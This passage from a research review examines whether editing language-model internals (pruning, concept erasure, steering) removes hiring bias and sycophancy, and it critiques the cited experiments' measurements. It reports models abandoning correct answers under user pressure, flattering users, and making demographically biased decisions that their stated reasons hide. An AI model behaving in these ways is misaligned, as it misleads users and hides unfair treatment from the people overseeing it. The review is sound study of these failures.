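The conclusion about who can fix the bias doesn't follow from the pruning results. Cuts chosen in other contexts may have done worse partly because they were smaller. Even if pruning generalises badly, a developer has other options that the experiment did not test, such as retraining on examples from many contexts. A developer could also run the same pruning method separately for each of the most common uses.

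Many deployers can't prune a model because they use it through an online service and have no access to its neurons. They can still add relevant numbers to the prompt, which removed the disparities in most scenarios of the GPT-4 audit. They can also measure the remaining gaps and stop using the model where those gaps are too large.

So the evidence favours dividing responsibility. Deployers should test for bias in their own use of a model, and developers should give them the access they need and fix faults that appear across many uses. How to divide liability when both fail is a legal question that depends on costs, contracts and incentives, which pruning experiments don't measure.

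## Does erasing a model's information about race or gender close the gap between groups?

Erasing this information can nearly close the gap. In the strongest result so far, an edit that hides race and gender from four mid-sized language models cut hiring gaps of up to 12 percentage points to less than 2.5. A similar attempt on two smaller models closed only part of the gap and in one case widened it.

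Erasure removes the information that the gap between groups depends on, and if none is left, the gap must be zero. Unlike cutting out "biased" neurons, it does not require knowing how the bias arises. However, it also removes the model's ability to recognise a person's race, which Shan and Mueller tried to preserve.

### Gaps that appear in realistic hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks asked language models whether to interview job candidates (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025). They used about 110 real résumés from IT workers and varied the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With short prompts these instructions seemed to work, and the gaps between groups in four open models were about 2 points or less.

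The researchers then added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This produced gaps of up to 12 points, always favouring Black and female candidates. In Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet also developed gaps, even after the researchers deleted the company description's passages about diversity.

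Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed these gaps. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decisions on 63 résumés when only the demographic cues changed, and none of its stated reasons mentioned race or gender.

Other researchers have also found that instructions are unreliable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women in a Japanese setting despite being told to disregard names and gender. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models told to ignore race and gender with the same models given prompts that omit both. The instructions mostly reduced the gaps, but they made the answers less like those given without the information. A model told to ignore someone's race can overcorrect, which is a reason to remove the information instead.

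### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks removed it with affine concept editing, a method from earlier work on refusal by Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose. For race, the procedure at each layer is:

1. Run the model on texts about Black people and on similar texts about white people. Average the activations over all tokens in each set, which gives r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract r₂ from r₁, divide each number in the result by the standard deviation of that activation, and rescale the whole list to length 1. This gives a direction, u. The division keeps a few highly variable activations from dominating it.
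3. Find the neutral midpoint between the two averages along u:

   b = (r₁·u + r₂·u) / 2

4. When the model reads a résumé, shift the activation v of every token so that its position along u is exactly b:

   v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The researchers computed a second direction for gender and applied both corrections together.

Suppose the Black average along u is 6 and the white average is 4. The midpoint is 5, so erasure moves every token in every prompt to 5 along u, whether it started at 9 or 4.5. Later layers then can't use that value to tell two candidates apart.

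Zeroing the direction would also make the values equal, but it is more likely to disrupt the network. In early tests, zeroing worked for Mistral Small and Gemma-2 but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3's unusually large activations may explain this.

Affine concept editing lacks LEACE's guarantee. Because of the division in step 2, u is usually not parallel to the difference between the two averages, so part of that difference survives the edit and a linear classifier might still detect it. Repeating the edit at every layer and token leaves fewer paths for the information to reach the model's output, but only testing the model's decisions can show whether the edits removed enough of it.

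### How well it worked

In those tests, the edit reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every realistic setting, and typically to under 1 point. The prompts still included the instructions not to discriminate.

Karvonen and Marks computed the directions from short, artificial decision scenarios rather than from résumés. The models showed almost no gap on these scenarios when told not to discriminate, so searching there for components that cause a gap would have found little. But the models still represented race and gender, and the directions also worked on real résumés. They transferred much better than pruning did, since pruning neurons chosen in one context closed less of the gap in another.

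The edit also worked when race was only implied. The researchers added membership of an alumni network to anonymous résumés, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of that gap. The original preference might not have been about race, since the colleges also differ in prestige and in other ways. But the edit used directions computed from names and explicit mentions of race, which probably would not have removed a preference based only on prestige.

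The table shows two side effects. The knowledge test is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the acceptance rates come from the realistic hiring prompts.

| Model | Knowledge test before | Knowledge test after | Acceptance rate before | Acceptance rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
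| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of knowledge was between 0.1 and 3.7 points, which is small for three of the four models. The changes in acceptance rates are more concerning. Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the less favoured half of the candidates lifts the average by only 6 points. Even closing two gaps of that size, one by race and one by gender, would lift it by about 12. The edit therefore closed the gap between groups but also unintentionally changed the overall acceptance rate. An employer could correct this by adjusting the threshold for an interview, but would have to measure the change first.

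### Two smaller models

A few months earlier, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They invented short profiles of university and job applicants, with names that suggest the applicant is Asian, Black, Latino or white. Gemma admitted 62% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants with the same qualifications. LLaMA's largest gap was in hiring, where it accepted 83% of Asian applicants and 50% of white ones.

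The search for a "race subspace", a set of directions that together carry race, used a method called distributed alignment search. The method takes two applicants, say Scott and Deandre, and records what the model decides when Scott's profile carries Deandre's name. It then trains a subspace so that copying only that part of Deandre's activations into Scott's run produces the same decision. The best subspace produced the same decision 85% of the time in Gemma and 72% in LLaMA, compared with about 50% by chance.

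These subspaces take up 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in Gemma's activations and 1,000 of the 3,072 in LLaMA's, so they probably contain much besides race. Nguyen and Tan either deleted the whole subspace or replaced each applicant's values in it with the average over a batch of applicants.

Their bias score is the standard deviation of the yes/no decisions across the four races for each profile, averaged over profiles, on a scale from 0 to 50. It is stricter than the gap between groups, because a profile where the model favours Asian applicants can't cancel out one where it favours white applicants.

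| Model and task | Bias score before | After averaging | After deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | 0 (rejected everyone) |
| LLaMA, admissions | 14.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| LLaMA, hiring | 26.8 | 37.8 | 0 (rejected everyone) |

Averaging reduced Gemma's bias score by 57% in admissions, from 13.5 to 5.8, and by 38% in hiring. A score of 13.5 means that race changed the decision for roughly three profiles in ten, and a score of 5.8 means about one in eight. Deleting the subspace reduced Gemma's bias in admissions even further, but in hiring it made both models reject everybody, which gives a perfect bias score. Deleting 500 random dimensions from Gemma also made it reject everybody.

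In LLaMA, averaging reduced the admissions score by 32% but partly reversed the bias, so that white applicants did best instead of Asian applicants. In hiring, the acceptance rate fell from 83% to 20% for Asian applicants and rose from 50% to 85% for white applicants. Complete erasure could not have caused this reversal, because the model would have had no information left to tell the groups apart. Race may have affected LLaMA's decisions through two routes with opposite effects, and the edit may have blocked only one.

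Averaging over a batch makes the replacement value depend on who else is in the batch, so the same applicant could get a different decision in a different batch. Affine concept editing avoids this by fixing its midpoint in advance. Nguyen and Tan could have done the same by storing an average from a balanced set of applicants.

They also tested whether a subspace found on one kind of prompt works on another:

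- In Gemma, the admissions subspace reduced bias in hiring from 7.3 to 2.7. But deleting a random subspace reduced it to 4.0, with a similar change in the acceptance rate, so only part of this improvement is clearly due to race.
- When they changed the admissions prompt from a paragraph to a bulleted list, averaging made Gemma reject almost everyone. A subspace found on lists did transfer to paragraphs, reducing bias from 10.9 to 6.4.
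- When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, averaging the subspace reduced bias sharply, but averaging the entire activation did about as well.
- In LLaMA, none of the transfers meaningfully reduced bias. With the subspace from one task, it accepted every applicant in the other.

### Why the results might differ

Karvonen and Marks knew about these failures, and derived their directions from artificial scenarios partly to test whether those directions would transfer. The two experiments differ in at least seven ways.

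| | Karvonen and Marks | Nguyen and Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 12 to 27 billion parameters | 2 to 3 billion |
| Part edited | One direction per attribute | 500 or 1,000 dimensions |
| How they found it | Difference between group averages | Training on swapped names |
| Where they edited | Every layer and token | One layer, last token |
| Replacement | Fixed midpoint | Batch average or deletion |
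| Racial groups | Two | Four |
| Prompts | Real résumés | Short invented profiles |

Neither paper varies these factors one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown. The most likely explanations seem to be where the edit is made and how large the edited subspace is. After an edit to the last token at one layer, later layers can still use the applicant's name from earlier in the prompt. And editing a quarter or a third of the dimensions risks disturbing information about grades and experience. Applying affine concept editing to the two small models, on the same invented profiles, would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

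### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) removed information about gender using a method they call SHIFT, in which a person picks out the features that carry that information. They trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts profession perfectly in that data, so the classifier could learn either one.

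A classifier built on Pythia-70M, a very small open model, to identify people's professions from their biographies mostly learned gender. On a balanced set of biographies, it identified the profession 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. The researchers found the 67 autoencoder features that mattered most to the classifier, read examples of text that activated each one, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession.

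Zeroing those 55 features raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Retraining the classifier on the same skewed biographies, with the features still zeroed, raised accuracy to 93.1%, as high as that of a classifier trained on balanced data. Accuracy on the worst-served group (such as male nurses) rose from 24.4% to 89.0%. Zeroing 55 random features changed almost nothing, so the improvement came from the choice of features.

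SHIFT did remove the classifier's dependence on gender, but later experiments with the same model showed that much of that dependence came from a few words that could simply be deleted from the text. Ten of the 55 features are at the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined tokens with one another, so these features can only respond to individual tokens, such as "she". Zeroing just those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6%, nearly as good as zeroing all 55. Deleting pronouns and titles from the biographies and training a classifier on the remaining text gave 93.7%, without any autoencoder.

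### Information that a model has but does not use

A model can carry information about race without showing a gap in its decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3% of applications with white-associated names and 27.1% of those with Black-associated names. Yet the difference between the two groups' average activations grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 near the end, then shrank to about 8 in the last layer.

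The researchers then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations for 32 white-named applicants it had approved. At some middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned almost all the approvals into denials. Adding differences between names of the same race had much less effect. Shifting the activations for Black-named applicants the other way also had little effect.

Forty times the normal difference is a very large change, so this result does not show that an ordinary prompt would create a gap in mortgage decisions. But Karvonen and Marks found a gap in the same model once they made their hiring prompts realistic. Finding no gap on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that erasure is unnecessary.

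Tripathy and Buckmann could not find any autoencoder feature that represented race, even though a simple difference between averages could change decisions. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) similarly reports that models spread racial and ethnic concepts over many internal units and reuse them across tasks. A direction can combine thousands of neurons, so spreading a concept over many units does not by itself prevent erasure. Reuse is a bigger problem because an edit meant for hiring also affects any other task that depends on the same direction.

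Training can change how much a model uses information it already has. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Each model chose between two candidates with different qualifications, whose résumés stated their gender, race and disability status. Models trained to be assistants selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

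To isolate the effect of alignment training, the study compared ten assistants with their base models. The training increased the female advantage by 396%, the Black advantage by 413% and the disability penalty by 152%. These increases are smaller than the percentages suggest, because the base models hardly responded to anything in the résumés. Training also increased the weight on qualifications by 235 to 352%. Relative to qualifications, the female and Black advantages grew somewhat and the disability penalty shrank.

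Wang and colleagues suggest that training data explains part of the difference between groups. In the safety data used to train Olmo 3, fewer examples mention disability than gender or race. Among the examples that argue for a group's equal standing, 40% fewer mention disability than race. This is a correlation across three groups in one model family, so it is only a plausible explanation.

Models differ in which racial group they favour. Gemma 2B favoured white applicants over Black ones, while Mistral Small did the opposite. Steering every model towards Black applicants would therefore narrow the gap in Gemma 2B but widen it in Mistral Small. Erasure doesn't require knowing which way the gap runs. But it affects only the attributes that someone chose to erase, so erasing race and gender would leave a penalty for disability in place.

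### Combinations of groups and indirect clues

Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two genders, and did not examine combinations such as Black women. Average gaps can hide a gap between combinations. Suppose a model gives Black women and white men 6 points more than average, and Black men and white women 6 points less. The average gap is zero for both race and gender. If the activations follow the same pattern, their averages are equal for the two races and for the two genders, so affine concept editing would find no direction.

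Wang and colleagues found no significant interactions between gender, race and disability, so the effects in their tests were mostly additive. If that holds elsewhere, closing each gap separately would also close the gaps between combinations of these traits. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a test of 18 models with résumés from a Singaporean context, reports that résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did better than those associated with Malay and Indian women. That could also be the sum of an ethnic gap and a gender gap.

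Those résumés were anonymous, but the models inferred ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies, so deleting names, the simplest form of erasure, may not be enough. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) removed languages as well, and nine open models still identified the intended group 76% of the time on average. The rate was 100% when the clues were strong and 9% to 69%, depending on the model, when they were faint.

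A model can infer a person's group without treating that group differently. When Chen and Xiao asked models to score each résumé, the scores differed very little between groups. When the models had to choose between two résumés, one group's selection rate was only 39% of the other's. But when ties were allowed, most models declared a tie at least 94% of the time. Forcing a choice between equal candidates can therefore make a tiny preference look like a large one. This is less of a concern for Wang and colleagues' results, because their candidates had different qualifications.

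The experiment with colleges suggests that editing activations could handle indirect clues better than anonymous résumés do. It should work when the clue produces the same internal representation of race as a name does. It would not help if the model directly penalized a hobby that is more common in one group, because that penalty would not depend on the representation of race.

A paired test also leaves out real differences between groups of applicants. *PopResume* (2026) points out that inserting a demographic marker into a résumé breaks the natural relationships between group membership and other traits, such as education or work history. Among real applicants, a model with no information about race could still select the groups at different rates because their résumés differ. Whether that gap is unfair depends on the fairness criterion, and the criteria conflict when the groups' shares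 of qualified applicants differ.

### When the group matters

For some questions, the correct answer depends on the group. The military draft in the United States applies to men and not to women, and a synagogue may consider religion when it hires a director. If a model's activations carry no information about gender, it has to give the same answer about the draft for a man and a woman, so the gap between the groups is zero but the answer is wrong for one of them.

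Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,000 questions on law, asylum, harmful language and other subjects for *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. Half of the questions call for treating groups differently, and the paper found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognising when to do so. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks it reviewed, 32 reward treating all groups the same. A model with race and gender erased could therefore do well on most of those benchmarks and still give bad legal advice.

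Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds to mentions of Black patients, but also to cocaine use and incarceration. When they asked the model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. Ablating the feature reduced this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%. Ablation would produce the correct share of Black patients only by chance, because that share is above zero and varies by condition. For conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as uterine fibroids, it may be higher than their share of the population.

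On more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk of a condition from their notes, ablating the feature did not reliably reduce bias. Ahsan and Wallace also warn against requiring equal rates in medicine, because a model might then ignore relevant clinical facts associated with race.

Affine concept editing has a practical advantage here because it changes the model's activations as it runs, not its weights. An operator could switch it on for screening résumés and off for questions about law or medicine. Someone would still have to decide which requests should get the edit, and a single request can need it for one part but not another. For example, an employer might ask a model to rank applicants and also to check whether any of them needs a religious accommodation.

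## Can a sycophancy rate be lowered by removing a sycophancy component?

Researchers have lowered sycophancy rates by steering, and in one small model this halved the rate with no loss of accuracy. But the rate also falls if the model starts disagreeing with everybody or starts ignoring the question. Few studies run the tests that would distinguish these outcomes.

Sycophancy is harder to erase than race or gender because a model needs the information that sycophancy relies on. A hiring decision rarely depends on an applicant's race, so a model can do without that information. But a model with no access to its user's opinions could not accept a correction or answer many ordinary questions.

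### Steering a few attention heads

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer under mild pressure. They asked two small models questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. After each answer, the user expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that became incorrect.

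For each attention head, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell from the head's output whether the model was giving in. They picked the heads with the most accurate classifiers. As the model ran, they shifted each of those heads' outputs along the direction defined by its classifier's weights, away from giving in.

| | Gemma-3-4B before | Gemma-3-4B after | Llama-3.2-3B before | Llama-3.2-3B after |
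|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 52.4% | 54.8% | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| Second answer correct | 42.6% | 53.6% | 37.2% | 49.3% |
| Sycophancy rate | 40.7% | 34.4% | 51.7% | 25.0% |

The fall in Llama's rate is convincing, but the fall in Gemma's could easily be chance. The percentages fit a test set of about 164 questions. If that is right, Gemma switched from a correct to an incorrect answer on 35 of 86 questions before steering and 31 of 90 after, while Llama went from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84.

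After steering, the models still seem to have corrected some wrong answers when challenged, so steering probably didn't lower the rate by making them keep their first answers whether right or wrong. The accuracy figures imply that Llama corrected about 25% of its wrong first answers before steering and 22% after, while Gemma corrected about 24% before and 39% after.

Genadi and colleagues also tried pushing the heads in random directions. This lowered Llama's sycophancy rate to 42.7%, so about 9 of the 27 points might come from disturbing the heads at all. A system prompt with an instruction to stay truthful lowered Llama's rate to 37.5% and left Gemma's unchanged. Steering the neuron layers, or the activations as a whole, worked no better than a random push, even though classifiers trained on Gemma's whole activations were up to 99.6% accurate.

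The effect was smaller on other questions. With the same settings, Llama's rate fell from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where the truthfulness prompt did just as well. On a set of school science questions, the rate fell from 53.4% to 46.7%. Stronger steering also moved the model's output distribution further from the original, but the researchers did not test how steering affected other abilities.

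### Steering against an expert's wrong answer

Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, tested deference to authority in five models with about 8 billion parameters each. They took 285 four-option MMLU questions and wrote a prompt for each wrong option, 855 in all, in which a fictional expert endorsed that option. They arranged each prompt in six ways, varying the order of its parts and the number of experts. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts on which the model chose the expert's answer.

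To build a steering vector, they estimated how much each token in the prompt contributed to a sycophantic answer, blanked out the top five, and recorded how the model's activation at the last token changed. They averaged this change over up to 50 sycophantic answers. They then added five or seven times the resulting vector to the activation at a late layer and rescaled the activation to its original length. The published formula adds the influence of the blanked-out tokens, though one would expect it to subtract that influence.

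The sycophancy rate fell in all 30 combinations of model and layout. With one expert, Qwen3-8B went from 57.0% to 25.3%. With two experts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 96.1% to 25.1%. Many of the rates ended up close together, and the researchers suggest that steering brings different models to a similar state in which they defer much less.

The steered models may instead have been guessing. With four options, a random guess matches the expert's wrong answer 25% of the time, and giving the same letter for every question matches it about as often. At least ten of the 30 rates ended between 24% and 27%, and none of the published ones is lower than 24.3%. A model that ignored the expert should have a lower rate. If it answered 60% of the questions correctly and spread its errors evenly, it would pick the expert's answer only about 13% of the time.

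Accuracy after steering would settle this, but Nguyen and colleagues report only the sycophancy rate. While choosing the layer and strength, they saw rates as low as 13% to 18% in three models, but each was the best of 20 settings on just 72 prompts, so these low rates are probably partly due to luck.

### How general disagreement can look like a cure

Suppose a model is given 1,000 false claims and 1,000 true ones, and agrees with 620 of the false claims and 900 of the true ones. Steering then turns half of its agreements into disagreements, regardless of whether the claims are true.

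| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with false claims | 620 of 1,000 | 310 of 1,000 |
| Agrees with true claims | 900 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 64% | 57% |

The model has become less accurate overall and less sensitive to whether a claim is true. It used to agree with true claims 28 percentage points more often than with false ones, and the difference is now 14 points. These losses wouldn't show up on a test containing only false claims, where the sycophancy rate would halve and accuracy would rise from 38% to 69%. Even a model that always answers no would have a sycophancy rate of zero.

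The remedy is to measure something that general disagreement would damage. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes ablating attention heads that carry the user's stated opinion. It ranks the heads by the sum of the model's accuracy with and without a misleading opinion in the prompt, so an ablation that merely breaks the model scores poorly. For tests in which the model picks between "agree" and "disagree", *Don't Blame The Preferences* describes a control that repeats the steering with the two options in reverse order, to separate a change in sycophancy from a change in how readily the model picks "agree".

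### Hearing both sides

Buchan designed the two-sided test described earlier to catch this problem. Six of its 25 topics have a clearly true side, such as that the Earth is round. Buchan prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to act as a friend in casual conversation, gave it the user's view, and asked for a yes or no. Each version of the prompt ran 20 times. The steering vector, which points from agreement towards disagreement, was taken from layer 8 of 32 using a subset of the topics.

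The experiment tested whether the vector reduces only sycophantic agreement, all agreement equally, or all agreement but some kinds more than others. The results fit the third possibility. On the seven topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89%, from 93% to about 10%. Agreement with true statements also fell, including that the Moon landing was real and that vaccines do not cause autism.

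The paper gives two figures for the fall in agreement with true statements, 14% and 20%, both relative to the baseline. The 20% covers all six factual topics. The 14% goes with a baseline of 95.7%, which is the average for five topics and leaves out the statement that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time. The model had agreed with that statement only 55% of the time before steering. If this reading is right, agreement on the dinosaur topic must have fallen by about half or more, so the fall was largest on the topic where the model had agreed least often.

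A random direction produced a difference of 7 points between the two kinds of agreement, compared with 75 for the real vector, so the unevenness is not a general effect of disturbing the model. A topic's dual-stance score, the lower of its two agreement rates, also predicted how much steering would reduce agreement, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones.

One exception was the question of whether zoos are ethical. The model agreed with both sides most of the time, yet agreement fell by only 24% instead of the predicted 72%.

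A general push towards "no" could still explain most of this. If the model answers yes in 20 runs out of 20, its probability of answering yes could be 97% or 99.99%. If steering lowers the log-odds of yes by 5, 97% becomes 18%, while 99.99% becomes 98.5%. The same push would reverse a shallow agreement and barely affect a firm one. Buchan acknowledges that the dual-stance score may measure how shallow an agreement is.

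The steered model also hadn't acquired stable opinions. On matters of taste, such as whether cats or dogs are better, agreement fell by 92% for one side and 75% for the other, so the model now tended to reject both. Its dual-stance score would look excellent. Rejecting both can be reasonable, but a model that contradicts whoever is speaking also scores well, and only its responses to true statements distinguish the two cases.

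### A better prompt worked better

The sycophancy in this experiment depended heavily on the prompt. When Buchan replaced the casual-friend prompt with a neutral question, agreement on three of the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5%. With a prompt asking for an expert's honest assessment, it fell to 2%. Under both new prompts, the model still affirmed every time the three true statements tested. Rewording the prompt therefore removed more sycophancy than steering did.

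Steering did the most damage under the neutral prompt, where there was almost no sycophancy to remove. At half the main experiment's strength, it cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. Under the casual prompt, the same strength cut it only to 97%. An operator who applied this vector to every conversation would make answers worse mainly in conversations that had no sycophancy to begin with.

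These are small samples, with three topics of each kind and ten runs per version. The vector also had a much weaker effect in another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, where agreement on sycophantic topics fell only from 96% to 85%.

### Why the vector can't tell the two apart

Buchan next tested whether the model represents sycophantic and factual agreement differently. For each kind, Buchan found the ten main directions along which the activations varied, then compared the two sets. Their overlap was 0.15, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Random splits of the same activations averaged 0.32, so the two kinds of agreement occupy different regions.

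The steering vector overlaps almost equally with both regions. The main directions for sycophantic agreement account for 31% of it and those for factual agreement for 33%, so adding the vector disturbs both. Buchan says the distinction can be read from the activations but can't be controlled by changing them, at least with this vector.

It would be surprising if the vector distinguished sycophantic agreement from factual agreement, such as agreeing that the Earth is round, because the vector is the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, and both kinds are agreement. Some of the separation between the regions could also reflect subject matter, since the sycophantic examples are mostly about pets, seasons and drinks, and the factual ones are mostly about science and history. Random splits can't rule this out because they mix the subjects evenly.

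### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, avoided that problem by keeping the subject the same. In their examples a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, or that it is 6, and the model agrees or disagrees, with or without praising the user. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no view, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy. They then computed one direction each for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise.

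In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.07. Praise had its own direction throughout. The same pattern appeared in other models, including Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that Buchan's vector came from too early in the network, where the signal is mostly for agreement in general. Taking the vector from a later layer may not easily fix this, because Buchan's method was also unselective at layer 16 and had almost no effect at layer 24.

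Steering along each of the three directions mostly changed only the behaviour that direction represented. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 points, averaged over layers, and the rate of the next most affected behaviour by 1.0. Steering was less selective for praise in Llama-3.1-8B, where it changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and that of the next most affected behaviour by 7.9.

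However, these tests mainly show that researchers can add sycophancy selectively. The models could answer the questions, so they almost never agreed with false claims before steering, and the researchers therefore steered sycophantic agreement and praise upwards. They also reduced genuine agreement with little effect on sycophantic agreement, but sycophantic agreement was already too rare to fall much.

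A harder test used questions about popular misconceptions, and Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's false belief in 49.8% of its replies. On these questions, the sycophancy direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours.

If agreement and praise are separate, reducing one may not reduce the other. In an example from Genadi and colleagues, the steered Gemma still apologises and congratulates the user on questioning it, then repeats its correct answer. Judged only on accuracy, this response would be a complete success.

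Praise also has no obvious target rate. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model's praise exceeds what the user's contribution deserves, given the user's likely ability. Warm praise for simple arithmetic suits a five-year-old but not an engineer. By this measure, praise was excessive in 12.0% of responses from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 32.3% from DeepSeek's V4 Flash. For Claude, the rate was 41.9% on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry. Subtracting a praise direction in every response would remove encouragement for the child as well as flattery for the engineer. It would also remove praise in chemistry, where Claude's praise is rarely excessive.

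### Easy to add, hard to take away

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) tested both adding and removing. They had Gemma-2-9B play three agreeable characters: a warm one who wants harmony, a charming one who wants approval, and an anxious one who wants to avoid conflict. A fourth, balanced character served as the baseline. The model responded as each character to 948 situations, such as a respected doctor praising a patient who has private doubts about her treatment.

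Subtracting the baseline character's activation from another character's activation in the same situation leaves the shift due to that character. The researchers found the main directions of these shifts. Adding eight of these directions at layer 18 while the model played the baseline character recovered 0.98 of the full shift in behaviour for the charming character, 0.86 for the warm one and 0.40 for the anxious one.

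Only the first of these figures is dependable. Its standard deviation across situations was 0.34, compared with about 2.3 for the other two. Because the other two varied so much around averages below 1, adding the directions must have overshot badly or pushed the wrong way in some situations.

Removing directions had much less effect. The researchers let the model play a character, deleted 32 of that character's directions at one layer, and measured how far the probabilities for the next token moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They scored the result as

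(D − R) / (L − R)

where D is the movement after deleting the character's directions, R the movement after deleting random ones, and L the movement after zeroing the entire layer. At layer 22 the scores were 0.063 for the warm character, 0.008 for the charming one and 0.012 for the anxious one. A second way of choosing the directions raised the highest score only to 0.068.

These scores mean that deleting the directions had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing a whole layer, after allowing for the effect of random deletion, not that the model's predictions changed by less than 7%. Zeroing a layer can be very destructive, so even a small fraction of that effect might matter.

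The measure also covers only the next token, which leaves out most of what a user would notice. The researchers did not have the model write replies after the deletion, so nobody knows whether it became less sycophantic. They deleted the directions at a single layer and only at the last token of the prompt, so later layers could still use the description of the character earlier in the prompt to restore what was missing, a form of the self-repair described above. A model following instructions to be agreeable may also work differently from one that is agreeable unprompted, although Jain and colleagues could still use activations to tell the three modes apart when the pressure came from the situation alone, without a character.

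So the experiment is good evidence that directions can be sufficient to produce sycophancy without being necessary for it. But because it didn't measure a sycophancy rate, it is weak evidence that removing directions can't lower one.

### Collateral damage

The most serious objection to removal comes from *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which reports pruning weights from two models, with the weights selected using only examples of sycophancy. The pruning worked by ordinary standards. The drop in sycophancy about facts extended well beyond the examples used to choose the weights, and both models did nearly as well as before on reading comprehension, factual recall and writing code.

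But the pruned models also became less likely to revise an answer when a credible source gave them new information. This happened in both models, in single exchanges and in long conversations. It makes sense if giving in to a user and learning from a document rely partly on the same mechanisms, since in both cases something in the prompt overrides what the model would otherwise have said. A general test of ability would miss this damage because it rarely requires a model to revise an answer.

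Retraining a small component instead of deleting it has its own risks. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes retraining only a handful of neurons linked to sycophancy in two Gemma-2 models. The paper warns that training so few neurons makes it easy to train too little or too much, which can make the model lose other abilities.

A successful intervention also doesn't prove that someone found the sycophancy component. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares a standard sycophancy vector with vectors for general roles, not designed with sycophancy in mind, and reports that the role vectors rival the targeted one. If several unrelated interventions lower the rate about equally well, the drop is weak evidence of where sycophancy comes from.

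### Steering during training

The timing of the intervention may matter as much as its target. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Arditi and colleagues computed directions for sycophancy and other traits in the usual way, by prompting a model to show each trait and then to avoid it. They then fine-tuned models on data that makes them more sycophantic and compared two ways of preventing the increase.

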